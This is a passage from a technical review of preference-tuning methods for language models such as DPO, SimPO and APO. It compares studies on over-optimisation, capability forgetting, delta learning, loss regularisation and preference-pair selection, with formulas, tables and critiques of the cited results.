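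The team also compared two ways of using ORPO, which normally combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage. When training started from the base model, the best learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the AlpacaEval 2 score was 14.8. When a separate SFT stage came first and ORPO then used only the preference part of its loss, the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the score was 24.1. The two searches covered different ranges, so they don't establish that the optimal rates differ twentyfold. But the gap fits the general pattern that a model which already follows instructions needs much smaller steps than one still learning to.

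### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied how answer quality changes with distance from the starting model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

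With all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. In the 6.9B model's most weakly regularised runs, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the first epoch and then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. The team tested only a few checkpoints in each run, so the real peak may be somewhat earlier or later. At the same settings, the 1B model moved further from its starting point and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model held up better, especially with IPO.

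This decline is known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured it in RLHF by letting a fixed "gold-standard" reward model play the part of human judges. Its labels trained a second, imperfect reward model, and the team tracked the gold score as they optimised against the imperfect one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their DPO runs, with win rates in place of the gold score:

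$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. If $R$ is the gain over the starting model, it peaks at distance $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, and a model at $c$ times that distance gets a fraction $c\,(1-\ln c)$ of the peak gain. Distance is the square root of the KL divergence, so a model with a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak has $c = 0.5$ and gets 85% of the peak gain. It gets 95% at half the KL divergence at the peak, 92% at twice, 61% at four times and none at 7.4 times.

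The curve is thus flat near the top, so a developer who stops well short of the peak loses little of the gain. The exact share kept depends on the formula. A parabola in $d$ fits the data about as well, and puts the share at 75% rather than 85% for a quarter of the best KL divergence. Either way, stopping short is worthwhile if other skills suffer as the model moves further from its starting point, as Llama's did.

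A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the intended preferences. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well answer length alone predicted the reward implied by the tuned model. The link was strongest in the smallest model and under the tightest KL constraints. A small or tightly constrained model may learn the simplest pattern in the preference data, such as a preference for longer answers, before it learns subtler ones.

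The Pythia models had learned only to write summaries, so the position of the peak may not carry over to instruction-tuned models. The team saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that the Zephyr team trained for three epochs and saw overfitting but no loss of quality. Zephyr's β of 0.1 may partly explain this, because the early declines came in the runs with the loosest constraints.

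### Whether one setting can stand in for another

Lowering the learning rate, raising β and stopping early all reduce the KL divergence, but they have different effects. The learning rate and the number of steps are the closest to being interchangeable, since their product limits how far a weight can move. By that measure, the Zephyr recipe that Liu and colleagues used is less cautious than the SimPO run that damaged Llama. Its learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, is half as high, but its 6,000 steps allow about six times as much movement. Stopping early also reduces the data used. A run that stops after a quarter of an epoch has learned from only a quarter of the pairs, whereas a full epoch at a lower learning rate uses them all. If the useful pairs are rare or varied, the full epoch should be better.

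Raising β works less well than lowering the learning rate. With the Adam optimiser, a higher β has little effect early in a run, and it acts only on the answers in the preference data. A lower learning rate limits changes to every weight, including those that matter for arithmetic. DPO and SimPO reduced Llama's maths performance by similar amounts, which fits this account, though the two runs differed in more than the reference model.

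Another option is to add an SFT term to the loss, which Meng and colleagues tried with SimPO on Llama. This raised the GSM8K score with five examples in the prompt from 55.7% to 64.1%, compared with 68.7% before tuning, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4. Halving the learning rate without the SFT term gave 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and almost no loss on GSM8K, though that GSM8K test had no examples in the prompt. In this one case, the lower learning rate looks better than the SFT term.

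A proper test would compare the maths scores of runs with similar gains in conversation, some limited by β, some by the learning rate and some by training length. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a grid of models that could supply such runs and measured KL divergence, but they compared the models on the tasks they were trained for, not on skills the models might have lost.

### Why loss and preference accuracy do not show when to stop

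Training programs usually report the loss and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Both are easy to compute, but neither predicts answer quality well. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted them against win rates, they found little or no relationship for DPO. For IPO, they found none among models of the same size. A weak relationship appeared across sizes only because larger models had both better training metrics and higher win rates.

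Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin. A model with a margin of 1 nat on every pair scores 100%, and so does one with a margin of 100 nats that has begun to produce repetitive text. The loss does depend on the margin's size, but it keeps falling as long as the margins grow. It also depends on β. A margin of 5 nats gives a loss of 0.47 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 0.01, so comparing losses at different values of β doesn't show which model is better.

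A more basic problem is that both numbers are computed on existing texts, while users see what the model generates. The loss also doesn't determine which texts gain the probability that rejected answers lose. Held-out pairs have the same problem because their answers are fixed too.

Other sweeps confirm the mismatch. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models put the two answers in the right order most often at β = 0.005, but at that value Mistral's score had dropped and Tülu 2 had broken down. Mahadik and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch on the smallest Qwen3.

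The log-probability of the preferred answer is no better as a stopping signal. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates first improved as it fell, then worsened as it fell further. To choose a stopping point, a developer has to save several checkpoints, generate answers to new prompts with each, and score them. For an instruction-tuned model, those prompts should also test maths and other skills outside the preference data, because the Llama model with the best conversation score also showed the most forgetting.

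## Before-and-after measurements: how much one round changes a model

Researchers can test a model on many skills and habits before and after one round of tuning. In the broadest study of this kind, scores fell by an average of 2.4% after DPO and 12.7% after SFT. DPO is therefore usually gentler, but some of its changes are much larger than the average. In another experiment, a model put almost every word in bold after a short DPO run at a low learning rate.

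### Seven models, two domains

*CapTrack*, a broad study, adapted seven released instruction-tuned models to legal work and, separately, to medical work, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. The models were Qwen 3 at 4B, 14B and 80B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B. The SFT mixture had 60,000 examples, half from the target domain, and the DPO mixture had 126,000 pairs, 40% from the target domain. The rest was general chat, reasoning and coding.

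The tests come from 28 benchmarks. Some measure what a model can do when prompted well, such as solving maths problems or answering in other languages. Others measure what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and which requests it refuses. The rest measure whether it follows instructions and formats, and whether it keeps commitments made earlier in a conversation. The team reports each change as a percentage of the starting score, which makes models with high starting scores look more stable. A loss of 5 points is 6.25% for a model that started at 80 and 12.5% for one that started at 40.

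All runs lasted one epoch. The SFT learning rate started at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and fell to a quarter of that. The DPO learning rate stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁷ after a short warm-up, and β was 0.1. The DPO settings also include an "RPO α" of 0.2, which the paper doesn't explain. In TRL, a parameter of that name sets the weight of an SFT term, so the training may not have been plain DPO.

SFT's learning rate was five times as high, which could have made it forget more, so the team ran a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, domain mix, learning rate and batch size for both methods. DPO's average loss was 2.7%, hardly more than before, so the difference in settings does not explain the gap. The paper doesn't state the shared learning rate, so we can't tell whether this result shows how DPO behaves at SFT's original rate.

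The legal results are evidence against another explanation, that the DPO models forgot less simply because they learned less. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models gained an average of 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with SFT. On the medical tests, each method did best on the kind of task its own training data contained. SFT improved every model at classifying causal claims in biomedical text, whereas DPO made two models worse and left one unchanged. When a judge model compared answers to patients' questions, it chose the DPO models' answers over the original models' in 69% to 89% of cases, but chose the SFT models' answers over the original models' in only 9% to 42%.

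### Losses hidden by the average

DPO changed the models more than the usual English benchmarks would show. It barely affected general knowledge, and Llama's reasoning score fell by only 1.2%. But performance in other languages fell by about 9%, with most of the loss in the Llama and Qwen models, and Qwen's performance at using software tools fell by 5.3%.

After DPO on the legal data, the Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, and Qwen's fell by 1.1%. The test has only 200 requests, so chance could explain part of a change this size. Still, a law firm tuning a model for better legal answers would not expect it to become more willing to help with dangerous requests, and a legal benchmark would not show that it had.

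SFT caused larger losses in most of these areas. Llama's multilingual score fell by up to 29.4%. The team's measure of answer length fell by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, but by only 3.4% for Qwen. Results often differed more between model families than between model sizes, and bigger models did not consistently forget less.

Some of these changes are hard to call forgetting. Shorter answers, for example, may suit a lawyer. In another test, the team cut off the end of each prompt, including the question, and counted how often the model still attempted the task. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after SFT because it refused more often. Refusing may be sensible when the question is missing, and the team warns that users have to judge such changes in context.

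### Recovery when DPO follows SFT

A round of DPO after SFT reversed some of the drop in scores. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below its starting point after SFT and only 1.7% below after DPO. Its coverage score, which measures how many of the expected points an answer includes, went from 14.1% below its starting point to 4.8% above. Maths and multi-turn conversation scores recovered only partly.

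The recovery more likely came from the preference pairs than from the reference model. About 60% of the pairs covered general chat, reasoning and coding, and their preferred answers could demonstrate habits that SFT had weakened. An SFT term on those answers would help too. The reference model is unlikely to be the main reason, since it does not pull the model back towards its old answers.

A recovered score does not prove that the old behaviour has returned. *CapTrack* raises the possibility that DPO compensates only superficially, for instance by padding answers. A padded answer could include more of the expected points without being better, so human readers need to check the coverage result.

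### Learning rate, LoRA rank and merging

In further experiments, the team tried to reduce the losses while keeping the benefits of tuning, concentrating on SFT, where the losses were greatest. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA at learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and ranks of 8, 16 and 32. At every rank, higher learning rates improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Raising the rank had the same two effects. LoRA therefore offers another way to limit how much the model changes, but it doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones.

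Model merging combines the weights of the tuned and original models. The simplest version is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The merged model is the original model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. The team also tried merging methods that discard most of the weight changes before combining the models. Every method they tested lost some of the legal gains as it restored the old behaviour, and the same happened when they merged a DPO model with its original. The most promising sequence was to run SFT, merge the result with the original, and then run DPO. This regained some legal performance while keeping part of the benefit of merging.

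The *CapTrack* results suggest only that a developer should not expect to find a learning rate or LoRA rank at which tuning causes no loss of capability. Some settings can still give a better trade-off than others, as the Llama 3 sweep by Meng and colleagues showed.

When the team replaced the legal data with general data from Tülu 3, refusal of unsafe requests fell further, but answers lost less coverage. The losses are therefore not limited to specialised data. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also helped some behaviours and harmed others.

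### SFT and DPO on the same weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. In one experiment, they started with Tülu 3 8B after SFT, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K. They took preferred answers from Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 75.7%, and rejected answers from Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 44.4%. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5%.

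SFT on the weak answers lowered the score. Geng and Lambert give two SFT results, 70.3% and 46.4%. The first presumably comes from imitating the 3B model and the second from imitating the 1B model, since each result is close to that model's own score. If so, 70.3% is the fair result to compare with DPO, because both methods would be using the same preferred answers.

Geng and colleagues found the same contrast starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fully trained release. In the table, "older models" rank below Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The average covers eight benchmarks.

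| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 78.2 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
| SFT on older models' answers | 77.9 | 59.9 | 8.9 | 56.1 |
| DPO on pairs from older models | 83.9 | 81.1 | 26.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 82.9 | 76.3 | 24.3 | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over Llama 3.2 3B's | 84.2 | 80.0 | 25.7 | 64.3 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B's answers over its own | 83.4 | 78.6 | 22.9 | 63.2 |

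Using SFT to imitate the older models lowered the average score by nearly eight points, whereas using DPO to learn to prefer their better answers to their worse ones did not lower it. Part of this gap may come from the learning rates, since the team searched from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT but only from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. However, when the model trained on its own answers, the team searched SFT rates down to 1 × 10⁻⁷, and SFT still did slightly worse than no training. DPO's gains were only about half a point, so there is better evidence that it avoided the damage done by SFT than that it improved the model.

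The quality gap between the two answers also matters. The team built 21 data sets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always preferring the larger model's answer. Performance improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Above that point, improving the preferred answers brought little further benefit once they matched the quality of the model being trained.

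### Jailbreaks and bold headings

The delta learning experiments also produced large side effects. The best data set, in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones, raised the Tülu model's average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The model still refused about 96% of plainly unsafe requests, but its average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data instead lowered it to 79.1%.

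Geng and colleagues suggest that the model learned its lower resistance to jailbreaks from the pairs, because Qwen 3B, whose answers were preferred, is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. This can't be the whole explanation, since the pairs from the two Llama models also lowered resistance, to 82.0%, although the preferred Llama is harder to jailbreak than the other. The team suspects that the shared prompts, taken from Tülu 3, offered too few useful examples of resisting jailbreaks.

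A simpler experiment shows the same process with a habit anyone can count. The team asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to include bold sections in its answers, and it produced 5.9 on average. They then trained it on answers with a fixed number of sections:

| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
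| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

When the preferred answer had one more bold section than the rejected one, DPO made the model write nearly fourteen times as many bold sections as before, far more than any training answer contained. In one printed example, most words were separate bold sections. The preference labels favoured more bold text, so no pair marked an answer as worse for having too much. Likewise, when the less flattering answer is always preferred, no pair marks an answer as worse for going too far in that direction.

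The run used ordinary, cautious settings, with a learning rate of at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 512 steps (16,384 pairs in batches of 32). With the team's declining learning-rate schedule, a weight could move by at most about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, less than 1% of a typical weight. These small changes were enough to transform the model's formatting, although the team tried a few learning rates and values of β and kept the combination that did best on held-out data, which may have favoured a setting with an extreme effect.

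### How two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues explain delta learning with a much simpler model, logistic regression. It has a student and two teachers, each represented by a vector $\theta$, and a vector $\theta^*$ that gives the correct answer to every yes-or-no question. The more closely a vector points in the direction of $\theta^*$, the more questions it gets right. Training moves the student, on average, in the direction

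$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. The better teacher has more of the correct direction in it, so some of that direction remains after the subtraction. The teachers' errors remain too, but in a space with many dimensions they are usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors. A small step along $v$ therefore does more good than harm.

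Suppose the student answers 74.7% of questions correctly and the teachers 70.5% and 63.1%, with unrelated errors. Moving the student along $v$ first raises its accuracy, but only to 74.9%. If training continues, the teachers' errors accumulate and accuracy falls towards 55%, below both teachers. A real run need not decline so far, because DPO gives a pair less weight as the model learns it, and the loss in this theory does not. Still, the calculation shows how the same pairs can improve a model in a short run and harm it in a long one. The real experiments produced much larger gains, which the calculation does not fully explain.

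### Distance from the starting model and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use in dozens of SFT and RL runs, then tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL preserved the old skills much better than SFT, even without a KL penalty.

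The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the tuned one. The average runs over answers from the starting model, not the tuned one. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models it explained 71%. The measure is therefore useful as a warning but can't replace tests of the old skills.

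RL keeps this distance small because it learns from the model's own attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts. If it learned to produce only those correct solutions, in their original proportions, it would be always right and would lie 0.92 nats from where it started. No distribution that is always right is closer. A model that always gave one particular outside solution, to which it originally assigned a log-probability of −40, would lie 40 nats away. (These two distances run in the opposite direction to the formula above, from the tuned model to the original. That version predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment, explaining 93% of the variation.)

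Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to test whether on-policy answers or negative examples reduced forgetting. RL caused little forgetting, with or without penalties for wrong answers. SFT and SimPO, which both trained on other models' answers, caused more. SimPO also trained on rejected answers, so negative examples alone did not protect the model.

Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with *CapTrack*, in which DPO caused far less forgetting than SFT. SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared models that had become equally good at a new skill, whereas much preference tuning only adjusts how a model uses skills it already has. They did not test DPO, so their experiment doesn't show whether DPO would have caused less forgetting than SimPO on that task.

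RL is not always gentler than DPO. *CapTrack* tuned three models on legal data with GRPO, a common RL method. Performance fell by about 4% on average, and Llama became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to required formats. In RL the model trains on its own answers, but the reward still determines what it learns from them.

### Counting forgotten items

A model can forget many things without a change in its average score. If it answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before tuning, then afterwards gets 60 of those wrong and 60 others right, its accuracy is still 70%. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, because learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

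On multiple-choice tests, some of the apparent losses are lucky guesses that did not happen twice. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues subtract the expected share of such cases,

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}})$$

where $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training and $k$ is the number of options. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and no wrong answer becomes right, the raw loss is 10%. The formula subtracts 2 points and leaves 8%. (The paper's own example gives about 6%, which does not match its formula.)

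The correction assumes that the model guesses afresh after training, but after a light round of DPO a model will often repeat its old guesses. In the example with 700 correct answers, the formula subtracts 3 percentage points from the raw loss of 6. If the round had caused only 20 real losses, or 2%, the corrected figure would be zero. For small changes, developers should therefore also report the raw count and compare it with the number of answers that change when they run the same model twice.

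Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, mostly using released models. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge, but clearly improved maths. When developers trained an instruction-tuned model further on reasoning, small data sets caused little forgetting and little improvement elsewhere, while large ones had mixed effects that no single factor explained.

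They also saw similar patterns after SFT and RL, unlike Shenfeld and colleagues. The released models differ in their data and amount of training, which could mask the effect of the method. The controlled runs isolate that effect better, but the survey suggests that it may be hard to notice among developers' other choices.

### Whether old behaviour is gone or only harder to reach

A model can answer a question wrongly after tuning even if it still has the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that followed the answer to a simple factual question with stray code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few examples in the prompt reduced the problem, and they also helped with general knowledge in the Llama model that Meng and colleagues tuned with SimPO. In these cases, the models still had the information but had become worse at using it without examples.

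Examples restored less of that Llama model's maths ability. Tuning may have damaged the ability itself, or the examples may not have been enough to bring it back. Recovery after a second round of training is also ambiguous, because the new data could either restore access to an old skill or teach it again.

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) claimed that RL changes only a small part of a network while SFT changes nearly all of it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this claim and traced the apparent sparsity to bfloat16 storage, which rounds away very small updates. When they trained with 32-bit numbers, the model performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. A finding that tuning left most weights untouched may therefore reflect the number format, and it does not show that old behaviour survives in the unchanged weights.

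The size of the weight change was also a poor predictor of forgetting. In the image experiment, total weight change explained only 34% of the variation in forgetting, and more refined measures of weight change explained at most 58%. Changes in the network's internal activations did no better. Some runs caused forgetting despite small weight changes, while others caused none despite large ones. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps therefore limits how far the weights can move but doesn't estimate what the model will lose. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how a larger KL divergence disrupts old skills inside the network.

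### Method, settings or data

The controlled run in *CapTrack* is the best evidence that the method matters, because DPO lost far less than SFT with the same learning rate and amount of data. A likely reason is that SFT trains the model to imitate every feature of the example answers, including their length and mistakes. In DPO, features that the preferred and rejected answers share mostly cancel, and the model learns from the differences.

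But RL's advantage over SFT can disappear when the training data change. In their image task, Shenfeld and colleagues found the set of correct labels closest to what the starting model already predicted. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and it kept as much of its old skill as the RL-trained model had. SFT can therefore cause little forgetting when the target answers are close to the model's own.

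DPO is gentle only if the differences between the answers are the ones the developer wants. With the same method and range of settings, the bold-section experiment produced 81 sections, 1 section or hardly any change, depending on the pairs. I would therefore be wary of any claim that DPO, or a low learning rate, inherently makes only small changes to a model. The data determine the direction of the change, including any unintended changes, and the settings mainly determine its size.

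DPO on unsuitable preference pairs can make a model worse even at a very low learning rate. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model to prefer answers from Qwen 72B to those from Qwen 32B or 14B. They tried learning rates as low as 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the model still became worse than it was before DPO. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable during training. The team suspects that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

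## Trials of added regularisation: loss terms, replay, adapters and merging

A developer can protect a model's old behaviour by adding a term to the DPO loss, selecting the preference pairs, mixing in general examples, training a LoRA adapter, or averaging the tuned weights with the original ones. Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting but sacrifices some of the intended gain, so these methods are only worth using if they preserve more of the old behaviour than a lower learning rate does at the same gain. The evidence for this is strongest for selecting pairs. Several of the loss terms improve the target behaviour, but their tests rarely measure forgetting separately.

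### Adding an SFT term

An SFT term, or imitation loss, rewards the model for making the preferred answer more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

This counteracts likelihood displacement by pulling the model towards the preferred answers, whoever wrote them, but it doesn't hold any of the old behaviour fixed.

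Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show how the term changes the gradient. The push on the preferred answer's log-probability now has the weight

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$$

The DPO term's weight in the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT term's weight stays at α. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT weight is 20 times the DPO weight at the start and about 1,500 times at a margin of 50 nats. A long run therefore gradually turns into SFT, which usually causes more forgetting than DPO. These ratios assume that the program sums log-probabilities over the answer. Some programs average the SFT term over tokens, so on a 500-token answer α = 1 gives it a weight of only 0.002, a twenty-fifth of DPO's starting weight. Values of α, like values of β, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the program sums or averages.

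Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Plain DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Adding the SFT term reversed the fall in the preferred answer but pushed its probability towards 100%, and both runs ended far from the reference model in KL divergence. The learning rate was a hundred times Zephyr's, so these results show the effect of the losses under extreme training rather than in a normal run. The best comparison for a normal run is still the one by Meng and colleagues on Llama 3, where an SFT term protected maths performance but halving the learning rate seemed to do so with less harm to conversational ability.

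### DPO-Positive and bounded DPO

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. If $\Delta_w$ is the change in that answer's log-probability, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta_w)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer by 6. The margin is 4, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. With λ = 5, the DPO-Positive loss instead rises to 1.04, which strongly favours reversing the drop in the preferred answer. The penalty discourages only the preferred answer from falling below its starting probability. Once that answer is back at its starting probability, the loss is the same as DPO's and can keep falling as the rejected answer becomes less likely.

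The developers of Bielik 11B v2, a Polish model, chose this method after trying several (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025). *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the method's usual abbreviation, DPOP, for a different method, which penalises the reference model's most likely answer and so pushes the model being trained away from it.

Cho and colleagues propose limiting the rejected answer's influence instead. Their bounded DPO replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At λ = 0.5 the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so making the rejected answer less likely can add at most 0.69 nats to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the preferred answer more likely. They prove that the preferred answer keeps at least half its original probability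 when there is a single pair and the loss falls at every step.

They compared the methods on models that had been through SFT on the preferred answers:

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.7 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.5 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 72.5 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 74.3 | 27.2 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO came first in all three columns, but each figure comes from one run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about two points at 7B. The scores also measure what the training was meant to improve, so the only evidence on retention is the KL divergence in the 100-epoch run, where DPO-Positive and bounded DPO stayed close to the reference model. All the losses used the same high learning rate in that run, so we can't tell whether DPO at a lower rate would have stayed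 as close for the same improvement.

### Anchoring each answer separately

The DPO loss fixes only the difference between two changes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the right direction for each answer depends on how good the model already is. If the preferred answers are better than the model's own, both answers should move apart, which is what their APO-zero loss does:

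$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$$

If the preferred answers are worse than what the model normally writes, APO-down lowers both, the rejected one further:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta_w) - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)$$

In APO-zero, the push on each answer weakens as that answer's probability moves away from its starting value in either direction. At β = 0.1, the push falls to 42% of its initial strength after a move of 20 nats and to 3% after 50. *Cal-DPO* (2024) also controls the two answers separately, by adding a squared error with a positive target for the preferred answer and a negative one for the rejected answer. Each answer's log-probability can then settle at a finite value, much as the margin can in IPO.

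D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested APO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four sets of 32,000 pairs. The benchmark was MixEval-Hard, a mixture of difficult questions with known answers, in two editions with different questions. The table gives the largest gain over the original model at any checkpoint, for the June and August 2024 editions:

| Preferred and rejected answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
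|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, as ranked in UltraFeedback | 1.1 / 4.3 | 0.8 / 4.7 | 2.7 / 4.8 |
| Llama's own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0 / 5.2 | 4.7 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 4.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision over Llama's original | 0.6 / 5.1 | 7.7 / 6.0 | −1.1 / −1.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | −5.0 / −3.1 | −1.7 / −4.9 | −6.5 / 1.7 |

The results mostly fit their argument. About 80% of the preferred answers in the first row came from models weaker than Llama, and APO-down did best there. On the revised answers, which were better than Llama's own, APO-down made the model worse. Picking the wrong anchor may therefore do more harm than using plain DPO.

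APO-zero's advantage over DPO on the revised answers is less certain than its headline figure. It was 7.1 points on the June MixEval-Hard questions but 0.9 on the August ones, or 4.6 and 1.6 points when averaged over all checkpoints. Every loss ran for 18 epochs with the same β and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which the team did not tune for each method. On held-out pairs, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero and later like APO-down, so a gentler DPO run might have kept more of the early behaviour. The team saved no checkpoint before the end of the first epoch, about 2,000 steps in. MixEval-Hard also combines many skills into one score, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

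The data mattered at least as much as the loss function. In the last two rows, GPT-4 Turbo produced the preferred answers, either by lightly revising the originals or by writing fresh ones. The revisions differ from the originals mainly in the improvements, while the fresh answers also differ in many irrelevant ways. Switching from revisions to fresh answers turned DPO's small gain on the June questions into a five-point drop.

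### Choosing pairs that cause less forgetting

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measured forgetting and gain in the same runs. The "alignment tax" is the general ability a model loses when trained on human preferences. The paper defines forgetting as the fall in the average score on MMLU, IFEval, GSM8K, a science test and a coding test, and gain as the rise in the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

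Their selection method, BALIGN, scores each pair on three risks. One is how far the reference model already favours either answer per token:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

A large positive value means the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a large negative value means it must change a lot to learn it. The other scores are the difference in length between the two answers and the similarity of the pair's vocabulary to that of general benchmark questions. BALIGN rescales the scores, adds them with a weight on vocabulary similarity, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

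To test each score separately, the team sorted the pairs by that score, split them into five equal groups and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each group. From the group with the lowest $\Delta p_{\text{ref}}$ risk to the group with the highest, forgetting rose from 0.08 to 3.48 points and the gain fell from 3.33 to 1.75. Across the length-difference groups, forgetting rose from 0.38 to 2.19 and the gain hardly changed. Across the vocabulary groups, the gain fell from 3.80 to 1.67 and forgetting changed little. All runs had the same learning rate and number of steps. Choosing different pairs can therefore reduce forgetting without reducing the gain, which a lower learning rate would not normally do.

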